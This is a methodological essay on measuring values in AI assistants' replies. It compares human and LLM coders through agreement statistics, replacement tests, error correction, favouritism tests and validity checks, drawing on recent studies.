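*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the reasons that people and models choose for their moral judgements. One set of scenarios asks whether an excuse releases someone from a duty. Suppose a man promised to feed his neighbour's cat, and his excuse for not doing so is that he prefers tea to coffee. Two readers may both reject the excuse, one because it is irrelevant and the other because breaking the promise is morally wrong. People most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9% of their reasons), while the most advanced models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. In scenarios about everyday morality, both groups most often cited the prohibition of injury and harm (41.3% for people and 34.7% for the same models).

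Those percentages describe groups, so they don't measure how well people agree about particular cases. Two people could each choose "irrelevant" 38% of the time and still rarely choose it for the same excuse. One reason to doubt that they would agree well is an earlier attempt, mentioned by Kiesel and colleagues, to sort arguments by five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity). Agreement was low because the foundations were vague.

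### The figures side by side

| Study | Material | Codes | Labels per unit | Coders per unit | Units | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chetvergov and colleagues, Russian texts | Human text | 10 | One | 2, from a pool of 12 | 1,000 | Kappa 0.582 |
| Kiesel and colleagues | Human arguments | 54 | Several | 3 | 5,270 | Average alpha 0.49 |
| Mirzakhmedova and colleagues | Human arguments | 54 | Several | 3 | 9,324 | None given |
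| Kostina and colleagues | Human interviews | 58, mapped to 10 | Top three | 6 | 12 | Alpha 0.389 |
| Chetvergov and colleagues, *STONIC* | AI answers | 10 | Several | 3 | 200 | Fleiss' kappa 0.415 |
| Rakshit and colleagues | Probably AI advice | 10 | Several | 2 | Probably 240 | Kappa 0.748 |
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen | AI moral explanations | 48 | Up to five | 1 person and an LLM | 100 | Jaccard 0.53 with the LLM; none between people |

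The coefficients for human text can't be applied directly to AI replies. Arguments in the 2022 collection average about 25 words and take one side. An assistant's reply may run to several paragraphs and give reasons for both sides, which gives coders more to disagree about. The boundaries between codes apply more readily to AI replies, because coders will need a rule to separate universalism from benevolence whether a person or a model wrote the text.

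The 200 answers in *STONIC* are the closest match to ordinary AI replies. Parikh's three coders had a similar result, an alpha of 0.46, when they coded how models treated insistent users. A team that codes values in AI replies can probably expect a coefficient between 0.4 and 0.5 at first, and has some reason to doubt a much higher one until it has checked how easy the replies were to code.

### Why don't people agree more?

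Overlapping codes explain some of the disagreement. Half of the models' errors in the Russian study were between neighbouring values, about twice as many as expected by chance. Chetvergov and colleagues also scored the models on four broader groups of values, and accuracy rose from 68% to 82%. Part of that rise is due to chance, because it is easier to guess one of four groups than one of ten values. Corrected for chance, the scores are about 0.65 and 0.76. Merging the values into these groups would still leave more than half of the errors, because 55.5% of the wrong choices fell in a different group from the reference value.

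Overlap should also cause mistakes in both directions, as it does for stimulation and hedonism, so it doesn't explain why models mislabeled universalism as benevolence ten times as often as the reverse. A clearer definition would probably help more with that pair than merging the codes, which would erase a distinction that a researcher may need. A shorter list also doesn't guarantee better agreement, since the crowdworkers with 54 values had a higher coefficient than the *STONIC* coders with ten.

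Another possible cause is having to choose one label for a text that expresses several values. Most texts seem to express more than one, since 94% of arguments in the ValueEval collection had at least two. The models' rankings in the Russian study suggest the same difficulty. When a model's first choice was wrong, the reference value was its second or third choice 67.7% of the time, rising to 87.5% when the wrong choice was a neighbour of the reference value.

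Yet the coders who had to choose one value had a kappa of 0.582, higher than the coefficients for the crowdworkers and the *STONIC* coders, who could choose several. The comparison is rough, because the Russian texts were unusually clear and the coefficients measure different things. But it doesn't suggest that allowing several labels is enough to produce good agreement.

The counts for the Russian texts also suggest that a group of ambiguous texts did not cause most of the disagreement. If 400 of the 1,000 texts expressed two values equally, each coder might have a 50% chance of choosing the reference label for those texts. If coders also chose it 97% of the time for the other 600, individual coders would choose it about 78% of the time overall, as they did. But both coders would choose it for about 665 texts and neither would for about 100, compared with the actual counts of 611 and 50.

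When one coder rejected the reference label, the other still chose it 77% of the time, almost the same as the overall rate. This fits better with texts that are all slightly uncertain, or with coders who make occasional mistakes, than with a mix of clear texts and texts where two labels are equally plausible. The result may differ for AI replies, because Chetvergov and colleagues' selection method probably removed many texts with two equally strong values. To test the effect of forced choice, the same coders would have to label the same replies in both formats, with a long gap between rounds and half of the coders starting with each format.

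The hardest part may be inferring a value that nobody states. Kiesel and colleagues give the example of an argument that anyone who commits a crime should be prosecuted. The coder has to decide whether it rests on proper behaviour, a safe country or something else. The interviews in Kostina and colleagues' study also required a lot of inference, and they had the lowest alpha in the table. The advice in Rakshit and colleagues' study, from models that had read the definitions, had the highest kappa. The *STONIC* coders disagreed mostly about whether a value was present, as one would expect if they differed over how much evidence was enough.

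None of these comparisons isolates the effect of inference. The interviews were also by far the longest texts, and an expert who has to reduce two hours of conversation to three values will leave out a great deal, even if the speaker states it plainly. Explicit statements can even cause mistakes. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues found that some coders became confused when an argument's conclusion mentioned a value, because their task was to identify the values behind the reason given for the conclusion.

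Ruth and Owen could test this with their own replies. A third person would first sort the replies into those that state a value in words and those that only act on it, such as a reply that shows caution by suggesting a trial period. If Ruth and Owen did the sorting, their opinions about what counts as evidence would affect both the groups and the labels. Ruth and Owen would then code all the replies in random order and calculate their agreement for each group. If they agreed well on stated values but poorly on the others, they would need rules about how much evidence is enough, and merging codes would help little.

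## Can a language model replace a human coder?

Ruth and Owen now have 10,000 replies. Reading them all at two minutes each would take one person more than eight working weeks, while an LLM coder could finish in an afternoon. It could suggest codes for a draft codebook, apply a finished codebook to the whole collection, or replace Owen as second coder when Ruth tests how reliable her labels are. Ruth can reject a bad code suggestion in seconds, but she will never see most of the mistakes if the model labels all 10,000 replies. The same model may therefore be good enough for one of these jobs and not for another.

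### Proposing codes, applying them and checking them

Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-Peer-Debriefer*, had models propose codes for interviews with software professionals and compared them with codes that people had written. On one research question, GPT-5's first attempt recovered 70.6% of the human codes, but only 23.6% of its own codes matched a human one. A program matched the codes by similarity of meaning, with a fairly loose threshold (a cosine similarity of 0.4, where identical codes score 1), so both figures may be too high. But an unmatched code may also describe something that the human coders missed. When GPT-5 revised its codes in a second round to stay closer to the speakers' words, it recovered 88.2% of the human codes.

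Ruth could use such a list to look for values she has overlooked. She should still read some replies and write her own list first, because she can't tell from the model's list what it leaves out.

Once a codebook exists, a model may apply some of its codes well and others badly. Ocumpaugh and colleagues, who coded interviews at a children's science camp, used GPT-4o for a code only if its kappa with a human coder was above 0.7. It passed on six of ten codes, and a person coded the other four. For "redirect", where a child changes the subject, two human coders had a kappa of 0.76, but the model's kappa with a human was only 0.39, and 65% of its redirect labels were wrong. The average kappa of 0.66 over all ten codes would have hidden the differences between codes. Three of the four codes it failed require a coder to compare an utterance with what came before it, so the model may have had too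 little context or used it poorly.

The third job is the easiest to misunderstand. Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello (2025), in *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, used GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 as the second coder for 204 passages from physics students' discussions. Two people had already agreed on one set of labels. The researchers tried different prompts, models and settings, and the best combinations reached kappas of 0.55 to 0.70 on four themes. They acknowledge that they may have fitted their choices to these passages. Ruth and Owen would have the same problem if they tested their codebook on pilot replies.

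If Owen agrees with Ruth after reading only the codebook, her labels evidently don't depend on her alone. But if Ruth adjusts a prompt until the model agrees with her, she is fitting the model to her own reading of the codebook. The resulting kappa measures how well the model imitates her. She needs to know that before the model codes the remaining transcripts, but Owen might still disagree with both her labels and the model's.

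### One model twice, or two models once

Running one model twice measures its stability. Suppose the model treats every balanced list of reasons as respect for autonomy, which Ruth and Owen's codebook excludes. It will probably make that mistake in both runs, and kappa will be close to 1. Disagreement between runs is more informative about accuracy. If two runs disagree on 10% of yes-or-no labels, one of them must be wrong on each of those labels, so their average error rate is at least 5%.

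A second model is a better check, but only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Suppose two models each mislabel 20 of 200 replies. If their mistakes are independent, the models will share about two and agree on 82% of replies. If they share 16, they will agree on 96%, although neither model is more accurate than before.

Models learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to share some mistakes. At least half of 20 models mislabelled some Russian texts in the same way, and adding more models to a vote would not have corrected those labels.

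### Do models agree with people as well as people do?

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one yes-or-no concept from each of 14 published political science studies, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent. They drew 100 texts at random from each study. The three researchers, all PhD students, coded every text independently, with no training or discussion. Thirteen models released between May 2024 and April 2026 used the same codebooks.

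Agreement among the three people ranged from an alpha of 0.87 for attacks on opponents to −0.02 for emotive language in parliament, so the researchers split the studies into two groups of seven.

| Measure | Studies where people agreed more | Studies where people agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between a model and a person, for every model except the oldest | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
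| How often a model matched one person when the other two agreed | 89% | 81% |
| How often a model matched one person when the other two disagreed | 66% | 65% |
| Chance that two randomly chosen models disagreed when the people were unanimous | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| The same chance when the people were split | 25% | 24% |

Models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, and both groups tended to disagree among themselves on the same texts. Human carelessness alone can't explain this, because it wouldn't make the models disagree more on those texts than on the rest. Nakamura and colleagues attribute the disagreement to ambiguity in the texts and the codebooks. Difficult texts with definite answers would produce much the same pattern, but even specialists in two of the subjects agreed with one another only 60% of the time on the texts where the models agreed least, compared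 with 93% where the models agreed most.

Rewriting an unclear codebook also helped. For one study, the new version raised alpha among three human coders from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with those coders. The coders had already coded the same 100 texts, so memory may explain some of their improvement, but it can't explain the models'. Two of the smallest models did worse with the new codebook, which was longer.

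The researchers had based their codebooks only on the published articles, so the codebooks may have lost distinctions that the original coders used. The researchers therefore repeated the test with three codebooks that others had written. One sorts political texts into three categories, and labels from six of its original coders were available. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with those coders at an average alpha of about 0.44, while the coders agreed with one another at 0.45.

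A researcher could apparently add either model to that group of six without making the group less consistent. But the group's labels are already unreliable, since 0.45 is far below the 0.667 that Krippendorff wants for even tentative conclusions. A model that only matches the human figure is also probably making about as many mistakes as a person. If two people choose between two labels, each label 80% of texts correctly, and make independent mistakes, they will agree on 68% of texts, but a perfect coder would agree with each of them on 80%.

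The word "equivalence" in the title is stronger than the design supports. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their untrained coders probably agreed less than a trained team would, which gave the models an easier standard to meet. The study also doesn't show how well models code replies by other models, because people wrote all the texts. The models did clearly better than the 165 crowdworkers who coded some of the same texts, which matters for projects that would otherwise hire crowdworkers.

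### How a replacement test works

In a replacement test, researchers leave out one human coder at a time and check whether the model could have taken that person's place. Suppose Ruth, Owen, a third coder and the model all label the same 100 replies.

| Coder left out | That coder's average match with the other two | Model's average match with the same two |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 84% | 82% |
| Owen | 83% | 83% |
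| Third coder | 79% | 85% |

The model does about as well as Ruth and Owen, and better than the third coder. But with only 100 replies, its two-point gap behind Ruth could easily be due to chance, and so could a larger one. If a model passed whenever the gap was not statistically significant, researchers could get almost any model through by using a small sample. They should instead decide beforehand how much accuracy they would give up to save eight weeks of work, such as five points, and pass the model only if the data rule out a shortfall larger than that margin.

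Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, devised a formal test of whether a model can replace human annotators, using a modest set of human labels. Across ten datasets, they found that models could sometimes replace people, and that closed models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones. Their test assumes that the same people label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the test for projects that divide the work among a changing group, as Moore and colleagues did with their seven coders. It repeatedly samples items and a few human labels for each, replaces one of those labels with the model's, and checks whether agreement in the mixed group is acceptably close to agreement among people alone. About 100 items were often enough. On real data, models passed in about half of the set-ups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

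A careless human coder makes any of these tests easier to pass, as the third coder does in the table. Percent agreement can also make a bad model look good on a rare code, so Ruth and Owen should run the test separately for each code, on a sample with enough positives.

### When the choice of model changes the result

Two models that both seem reasonable can give very different totals. For *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) collected 588 morals that people in 14 language groups had written for 14 stories. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each moral expressed each of Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o found none of the ten in 35.9% of the morals (about 211), while Gemini found none in 4.8% (about 28).

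Yet across all the morals in the study, including some written by models, the two coders' answers matched on 85.3% of the yes-or-no questions, and their rankings of the values by frequency were similar (a rank correlation of 0.867). Gemini seems to have a lower threshold for a yes. Either model would do for finding the most common values, but an estimate of how often people's morals express any value at all would depend on the model. No one coded the morals by hand, so we can't tell which model was more accurate. Wu and Piper sensibly use the labels only for comparisons.

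Comparisons between groups can also be wrong when they rely on a model's labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 social science labelling tasks with 18 models and several prompts per task. They used the models' labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They checked whether human labels led to the same conclusions.

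GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference 26% of the time when the human labels showed none. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. If the two kinds of cases count equally, GPT-4o led to the wrong conclusion 31% of the time, the best result of any model. The smallest models led to the wrong conclusion about half the time. Even when GPT-4o's labels showed a difference in the right direction, its size was off by about 40% on average.

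Someone who wanted a particular answer could do much more damage by choosing the model and prompt after seeing the results. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68.3% of those with a difference, at least one combination reversed it. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report every combination they try. That seems the least readers should expect, because they otherwise can't tell whether a paper reports only the combination that gave the desired answer.

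High accuracy doesn't prevent these errors if the coder makes more mistakes on one group of transcripts than another. Suppose two assistants both respect the user's autonomy in 20% of replies, and an LLM coder identifies every case. It also wrongly marks 2% of the first assistant's other replies and 8% of the second's, perhaps because the second ends more replies with polite questions. The coder is right 96% of the time overall, but its labels give rates of 21.6% for the first assistant and 26.4% for the second. With 1,000 replies from each, that difference is statistically significant. Baumann and colleagues found that some models distorted conclusions more than random errors would have at the same accuracy, which suggests that real mistakes are often uneven. They also found that models that passed the test by Calderon and colleagues could still lead to wrong conclusions.

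Only part of the 31% is due to using a model. The figure includes results that moved only slightly across the threshold for statistical significance, and error rates approached 70% near that threshold. A second team of human coders would also have changed some of those conclusions. The models are also old, and newer ones may do better, although increasing model size brought diminishing improvements within each family.

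### Correcting a count

If Ruth knows how often a model makes each kind of mistake, she can correct its totals. Suppose it flags 15% of the 10,000 replies for financial caution. It catches 80% of the real cases and correctly clears 95% of the other replies, so it wrongly flags 5% of them. If p is the true share, then:

0.80p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.15, so p = 0.10 / 0.75 = 13.3%

If the model clears only 90% of the other replies, the same 15% means something quite different:

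0.80p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.15, so p = 0.05 / 0.70 = 7.1%

A five-point change in one error rate nearly halves the estimate. Most replies don't express financial caution, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms. If only 85% of those replies were correctly left unflagged, false alarms would account for every flag, and the true share of replies expressing caution would be zero.

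Ruth therefore has to know that rate precisely. If she checks 200 replies without financial caution and the model correctly codes 190 of them as having none, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 91% to 97%. The corrected share could then be from roughly 8% to 16%, even if she knew the 80% exactly. She also has to measure both rates on replies like the ones she is counting, because rates from career advice may not hold for health advice.

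A more direct method is to have a person code a random sample of the same collection and measure how far the model's percentage is off. Suppose Ruth codes 500 of the 10,000 replies. She marks 46 of them (9.2%) and the model marks 76 (15.2%), so the model is six points too high. She subtracts six points from the model's 15% for the whole collection and gets 9%.

This removes the bias but may not make her estimate more precise. Suppose the model alone marked 40 of the 500 replies and Ruth alone marked 10. The corrected estimate then has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, slightly worse than the 2.5 points for the 9.2% she gets from her own labels alone. For a code this common, the simple correction helps only if she and the model disagree on fewer than about 8 or 9% of replies, and here they disagree on 10%. Giving the model's labels a little less than half their full weight would reduce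 the margin to about 2.1 points.

Baumann and colleagues tested two more general methods that can also correct comparisons between groups. Design-based supervised learning combines the model's labels with a human-coded sample. It works even if the model is badly biased, as long as every item had a known, nonzero chance of entering the sample. Confidence-driven inference has people code more of the items the model is likely to get wrong, corrects for that uneven sampling, and estimates how much weight to give the model's labels. Ruth couldn't use either method on replies she had picked because they looked interesting, since she wouldn't know their chances of selection.

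Both methods reduced false positives, and confidence-driven inference brought them down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But corrected analyses missed real differences far more often, by up to 60 percentage points, than analyses that mixed human and model labels. Using 1,000 human labels and no model gave the lowest overall error rate on average, about 20%.

Baumann and colleagues also emphasise that 100 human labels alone gave few false positives, at around 10%. A low rate is weak evidence that a method works well, because labels assigned at random gave only 8%. Random labels seldom reveal any difference, real or not, and a very small sample has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

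All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. If Ruth is more generous than Owen, a figure corrected with her labels estimates what she would have found by reading everything. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when some texts have no single right label. If 25% of replies clearly respect the user's autonomy and another 3% could be read either way, the range is 25% to 28%. This range is too narrow if the coders overlook some of the ambiguous replies.

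### Models that code their own family

An LLM coder may be more generous to replies that resemble what it would have written. This is a concern for the catalogue of Claude's values, which Claude itself extracted, but there is little direct evidence either way. The closest comes from Wu and Piper, who had GPT-4o and Gemini label 392 morals written by those same two models, as well as morals written by humans. GPT-4o found none of Schwartz's values in 2.6% of the model-written morals and 35.9% of the human-written ones. Gemini found none in 0.1% and 4.8%, respectively.

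Each coder therefore found values more often in the models' morals than in people's, and favouritism towards its own model family can't fully explain the difference. Even if Gemini wrote all of the 2.6% of model morals in which GPT-4o found no value, GPT-4o would still have found at least one value in about 95% of Gemini's morals. Models may state values more plainly than people do, or LLM coders may find any LLM's wording easier to classify. Only human labels could separate these explanations.

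Ruth and Owen could test for favouritism by having a Claude model and a GPT model code the same replies from both families. They would code those replies themselves as well, without knowing which assistant wrote them. The results might look like this:

| Replies written by | Ruth and Owen find autonomy in | Claude finds it in | GPT finds it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30% | 38% | 33% |
| GPT | 30% | 32% | 33% |

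Here GPT overcounts by three points for both assistants, while Claude overcounts by two points for GPT's replies and eight for its own family's. If Ruth and Owen had used only Claude as a coder, they would have concluded that Claude respects autonomy more than GPT does. If they had used both models but no human labels, they would have seen the coders disagree about Claude's replies, but they couldn't have known whether Claude was overcounting or GPT was undercounting.

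## Does agreement show that the labels are right?

If Ruth and Owen give a reply opposite labels, one of them must be wrong, provided the reply has a right label at all. Coders who often disagree therefore can't both be accurate, which is why valid labels have to be reliable. Arguing in the other direction takes an extra assumption. Suppose they agree on 90% of replies, are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. If each is right with probability a, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

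a² + (1 − a)² = 0.90

This has two solutions, a = 0.947 and a = 0.053. The second is implausible because Ruth and Owen have read the replies and understood the codebook, but the agreement figure fits both solutions equally well. If their mistakes are not independent, any accuracy from 5% to 95% is possible.

### When coders share a mistake

Coders most often make the same mistakes because they had the same training. Ruth and Owen both leave balanced lists of reasons unmarked for autonomy because they follow the same codebook rule. If that rule is wrong, they will make the same mistake every time and still agree.

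Coders who have never met can also share a bias. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study by Matz and colleagues in which people and ChatGPT read transcripts of speed dates and scored how attracted the daters were. The human and ChatGPT scores correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but at only about 0.12 with whether the daters had exchanged contact details. Both people and ChatGPT treated negative words as a sign of rejection, although in these transcripts such words weakly predicted attraction. The correlations are low and come from one study, but a researcher who didn't know the outcome would have taken the agreement as evidence that the scores were right.

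Coders can also agree because they have made a code too easy. Suppose Ruth and Owen narrow their autonomy entry to replies that contain a phrase such as "it's up to you". They now agree on all 200 replies, and kappa is 1. If 60 replies respect the user's autonomy but only 25 of them contain such a phrase, the coders miss the other 35. If 10 other replies use such a phrase about matters such as formatting, 10 of the 35 yes labels are wrong.

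### A blind test of human and model labels

Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, asked an outside expert to judge labels without knowing who had assigned them. The labels described 2,560 messages from teachers' conversations with an AI platform for schools. The codebook had 72 codes, such as grading and unit planning, and each message received about two codes on average. Three people with backgrounds in education coded the messages after three rounds of calibration, and all three coded about 285 of them. Five language models applied the same codebook.

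The expert preferred people's and models' codes about equally often, even though models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. The average Jaccard overlap, the share of assigned codes that two coders have in common, was 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model. The expert, who had a doctorate in education and had taught in schools, compared 855 pairs of code sets, including 555 that paired a person's set with a model's. The expert had a preference in 515 of those 555 pairs and chose the person's set in 265 (51.5%, with a 95% interval from 47.0% to 55.9%).

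This near-tie is an average over models of very different quality:

| Model | Average overlap with people | Comparisons won against a person |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.322 | 60 of 102 (58.8%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.340 | 59 of 102 (57.8%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.330 | 52 of 106 (49.1%) |
| GPT-4o | 0.234 | 41 of 103 (39.8%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.276 | 38 of 102 (37.3%) |

The top three models together won 55% of their comparisons and the other two won 39%, so a different choice of models would have changed the 51.5% figure. The two models that overlapped least with people were also the two that the expert liked least. Agreement with people therefore helped somewhat to spot weak models, but it was misleading about how the better models compared with people.

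The expert didn't know the source of each set but could see how many codes it contained. GPT-4o left 40.7% of messages uncoded, compared with 2.2% for people, so it may have lost some comparisons because the expert preferred sets with more codes.

### Where the expert sided with the models

Liu and colleagues also calculated how often the expert preferred the set that contained a given code when the other set did not.

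| Code | Overlap on this code | Expert preferred the code when a person applied it | Expert preferred the code when a model applied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special education | 0.53 between people and models | 64% | 64% |
| English language arts skills | 0.48 between people | 30% | 61% |
| Entire lesson planning | 0.50 between people | 32% | 56% |
| Unit planning | 0.56 between people | 0 of 3 | 79% |
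| Inquiry and deep questions | 0.15 between people and models | 23% | 65% |
| Tiered scaffolding (support adapted to students' levels) | Low between people and models | 86% | 27% |
| Summative assessments (tests of what students have learned) | Low between people and models | 75% | 21% |
| Multimedia use for instruction | Low between people and models | 71% | 35% |

Human coders agreed with one another fairly well for this codebook on language arts, lesson planning and unit planning, but the expert sided with the models. The expert sided with the human coders on the last three codes, which the models applied too freely. According to Liu and colleagues, these codes depend on a teaching purpose that the message implies but doesn't state, and current models don't reliably recognise it.

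They explain the first group by saying that the human coders shared too narrow a reading and missed cases. That would explain why the expert accepted the models' additional labels, but not why the expert rejected most of the labels that only a person had applied. Coders who are too strict should usually be right when they do apply a code. Perhaps the human coders looked for the wrong thing. But the expert chose between whole sets of codes, so a code could also be rejected because of the other codes in its set.

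The evidence for a mistaken human consensus is limited. An overlap of about 0.5 means that when at least one of two people applied a code, both did only about half the time. Each comparison also used only one person's labels, and the other two coders might also have rejected the labels that the expert rejected. The study would have tested consensus more directly if the expert had judged only labels that all three coders had applied.

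The counts per code are also small, with a median of 18 contested comparisons. A rate of 61% from 18 cases has a 95% interval of about 39% to 80%, and with more than 70 codes, a few large gaps will arise by chance.

The study's greatest weakness is that it used only one expert. If three coders read "unit planning" one way and the expert another, the coders may share a bias or the expert may have an unusual view. Liu and colleagues accept that another expert might side with the human coders, and that their results show only that agreement and quality can diverge. Yet they write that handing 12 of the codes to models would improve the coding. A team should get a second expert's opinion on the same pairs before doing that.

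### A codebook can leave things out

Coders can also apply every code correctly and still give a poor picture of the material if the codebook has no code for much of what happens in it. Calculating kappa for each code can't reveal this, because each kappa measures agreement only on a code already in the codebook.

Focsan and colleagues found this problem in both codebooks they tried on tutoring sessions. In the audio sessions, TalkMoves, the codebook for classroom talk, was more reliable than the newer codebook, with a kappa of 0.96 against 0.74. But in those sessions the coders labelled an average of only 26 of about 200 utterances with TalkMoves and 41.5 with the newer codebook. Three of the ten TalkMoves codes concern discussion among a group of students and never applied in one-on-one tutoring.

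The coders' comments are better evidence of how much a codebook captures of what matters than the number of labels, which a vague code would also increase. The coders often had to choose "No Code" with TalkMoves, and even the newer codebook lacked codes for explaining something directly and for checking that a student had understood. They rated both codebooks 4.5 for clarity, but rated TalkMoves only 1.25 for exhaustiveness and the newer one 1.75. With six sessions and two coders, the exact figures matter less than the missing codes the coders identified.

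### Checking the definition

Before coding starts, a researcher can look for such gaps by asking an expert who did not write the codebook to review it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) uses the term content validity for whether a test covers all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure. For Ruth and Owen's codebook, the expert might be a philosopher who works on autonomy or a careers adviser who has watched people make such decisions.

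The expert's job is easier if the definition has separate parts, because the expert can object to one part without rejecting the whole code. Pita suggests splitting a code into yes-or-no questions, requiring the coder to support each answer with words from the text, and stating a rule for combining the answers. For care, one of the values in moral foundations theory, the questions are whether the text refers to suffering or vulnerability, whether someone's welfare is really at stake, and whether the writer takes a stance on it. For a clinical report of an injury, the first two answers may be yes, but the third is no. For autonomy, Ruth could ask whether the reply concerns a decision about the user's own life, and whether it treats the user as the one to make it.

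Pita has so far published the procedure without a full demonstration. The procedure also sets each question's weight by fitting the combining rule to human labels, so a bias the human coders share could still affect the results. Pita relies on the researcher to notice when a weight makes no theoretical sense.

### Contrast cases

A code for autonomy should separate replies that are known to differ in autonomy. Ruth could give the same 50 questions to two copies of an assistant, one instructed to leave decisions to the user and the other to make decisions for them. If coders who can't see the instructions apply the code about equally often to both, then either the instructions didn't work or the code doesn't measure autonomy. She should also make pairs of replies that differ only in politeness, which should get the same label.

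Training can create contrast cases on a much larger scale. For *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of four language models on one value at a time. They then tested the copies in scenarios where two values required different actions, and an LLM scored how well each copy's behaviour fitted each value. Training on a value consistently raised its score. The researchers treat this as evidence that the training worked, but it is also evidence that the scores reflect the value, because scores unrelated to it would not have risen. This evidence is weaker if LLMs also selected the training examples, since they could have misread the value in the same way when selecting and when scoring.

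Researchers can test reasoning codes against a known difference, such as which model wrote each text. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM to compare the written reasoning of two models, propose codes for the differences and apply them to new examples. A simple statistical classifier then used the codes to predict which model had written each text, and it was right 80% to 100% of the time when the models differed greatly in size, origin or specialism.

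The codes therefore captured real differences, but this doesn't show that every code has the right name. On programming questions, for example, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus spent many steps checking that its answer was in the required format. A code called "verification" could help identify that model but mislead readers into thinking it checks its logic unusually carefully.

### Predicting what the model does next

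If a label describes a lasting tendency, it should help predict later behaviour. Ruth could code an assistant's first reply about the repair shop, then have the user say they have resigned anyway. If the assistant is no more likely to accept the decision after a reply with the autonomy code than after other replies, the code may describe only the wording of one message. Whoever codes the later reply must not see the first label.

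*GYROval* (2026) cites discouraging results from a related kind of measurement. When Shen and colleagues probed models for the importance they gave to values, that importance correlated at only 0.1 to 0.3 with the models' ratings of corresponding actions. These measurements didn't come from coded transcripts, so codes based on ordinary replies may do better, but researchers would have to show that.

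Liu, Bhatia and colleagues tested whether similar values change together when a developer trains a model on one of them. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted which values changed together, with a correlation of 0.05. The best methods, which compared the model's internal activity as it applied each value, reached 0.45. So two value labels can have similar meanings even when training on one value has little effect on the other.

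### Comparing taxonomies and repeating the clustering

Ruth can also check her autonomy labels against a second taxonomy. They should correlate with labels for Schwartz's self-direction (convergent validity), and less strongly with labels for something else, such as politeness (discriminant validity). If they correlate just as strongly with the politeness labels, her coders may be responding to a courteous tone.

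Liu, Bhatia and colleagues regrouped the 266 values from the second level of the Claude catalogue based on a model's internal activity, and obtained four groups: attunement (supporting people and relationships), rigor, stewardship (the welfare of society and third parties) and integrity. These partly resemble the catalogue's own top-level groups, since both systems have a group for doing tasks well and one for avoiding harm.

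They then applied each system to 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, and tested whether values in the same group had similar effects in training. The score is the number of standard deviations a grouping is above random groups of the same sizes. It was 2.61 for the new system, 1.62 for a third taxonomy called LitmusValues and 0.95 for the Claude catalogue. By this test, the catalogue's groups are hard to distinguish from random ones, which is a good reason not to use them to predict the effects of training. But Huang and colleagues built them to organise what Claude says in conversations, and the test doesn't measure how well they do that.

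Repeating a clustering shows whether its groups depend on chance. In *AgentGrad* (2026), an LLM sorted each set of feedback texts into groups five times. The paper compares the runs with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how consistently two runs put the same pairs of items together and, like kappa, corrects for chance. The index was 0.515 for one set of texts and 0.412 for another, where 1 means identical groups. The paper reasonably treats this as evidence of recurring structure, but many texts must have changed groups between runs.

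Broad themes may recur across repeated analyses more reliably than exact groups. Chen and colleagues built one of their sets of reasoning codes five times from different random starting points. The resulting 93 codes fell into 17 clusters of similar meaning. Eleven clusters contained codes from at least four runs, and one came from a single run. This suggests that most of the themes didn't depend on the starting point, although it doesn't show that a particular text would receive the same codes each time. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), a study of repeated AI analyses of customer feedback, points out that groups that persist can still be wrong.

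### What a stated reason can show

Coding the reasons for a verdict can reveal differences that don't show up in the verdict itself. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, three leading models gave the same moral verdict as most human coders in 88% to 89% of cases. But when people and models named the principles that made an action wrong, their choices had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.35. The overlap between people was also low, at 0.42, so the models' reasons differed from a typical person's only somewhat more than another person's would have.

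Such codes describe what a model wrote in defence of an answer. They can't show what caused the answer, because the model could have written the same text whether or not the stated reason influenced it. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined pairs of opposite answers that the same model gave under two conditions. The written reasoning in those pairs had a similarity of 0.784, or 96% of the similarity between pairs with the same answer. If the stated reasons had determined the answers, we would expect them to change more when the answer was reversed. GPT-4o was the only model in the study whose reasoning changed significantly.

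This similarity score is crude. Arguments for and against resigning would both involve savings, rent and customers, and the score may not reflect the few words that reverse the conclusion. But many reasoning codes are just as crude. A coder would correctly mark "appeal to consequences" in both arguments, and the label wouldn't help explain why the model switched sides.

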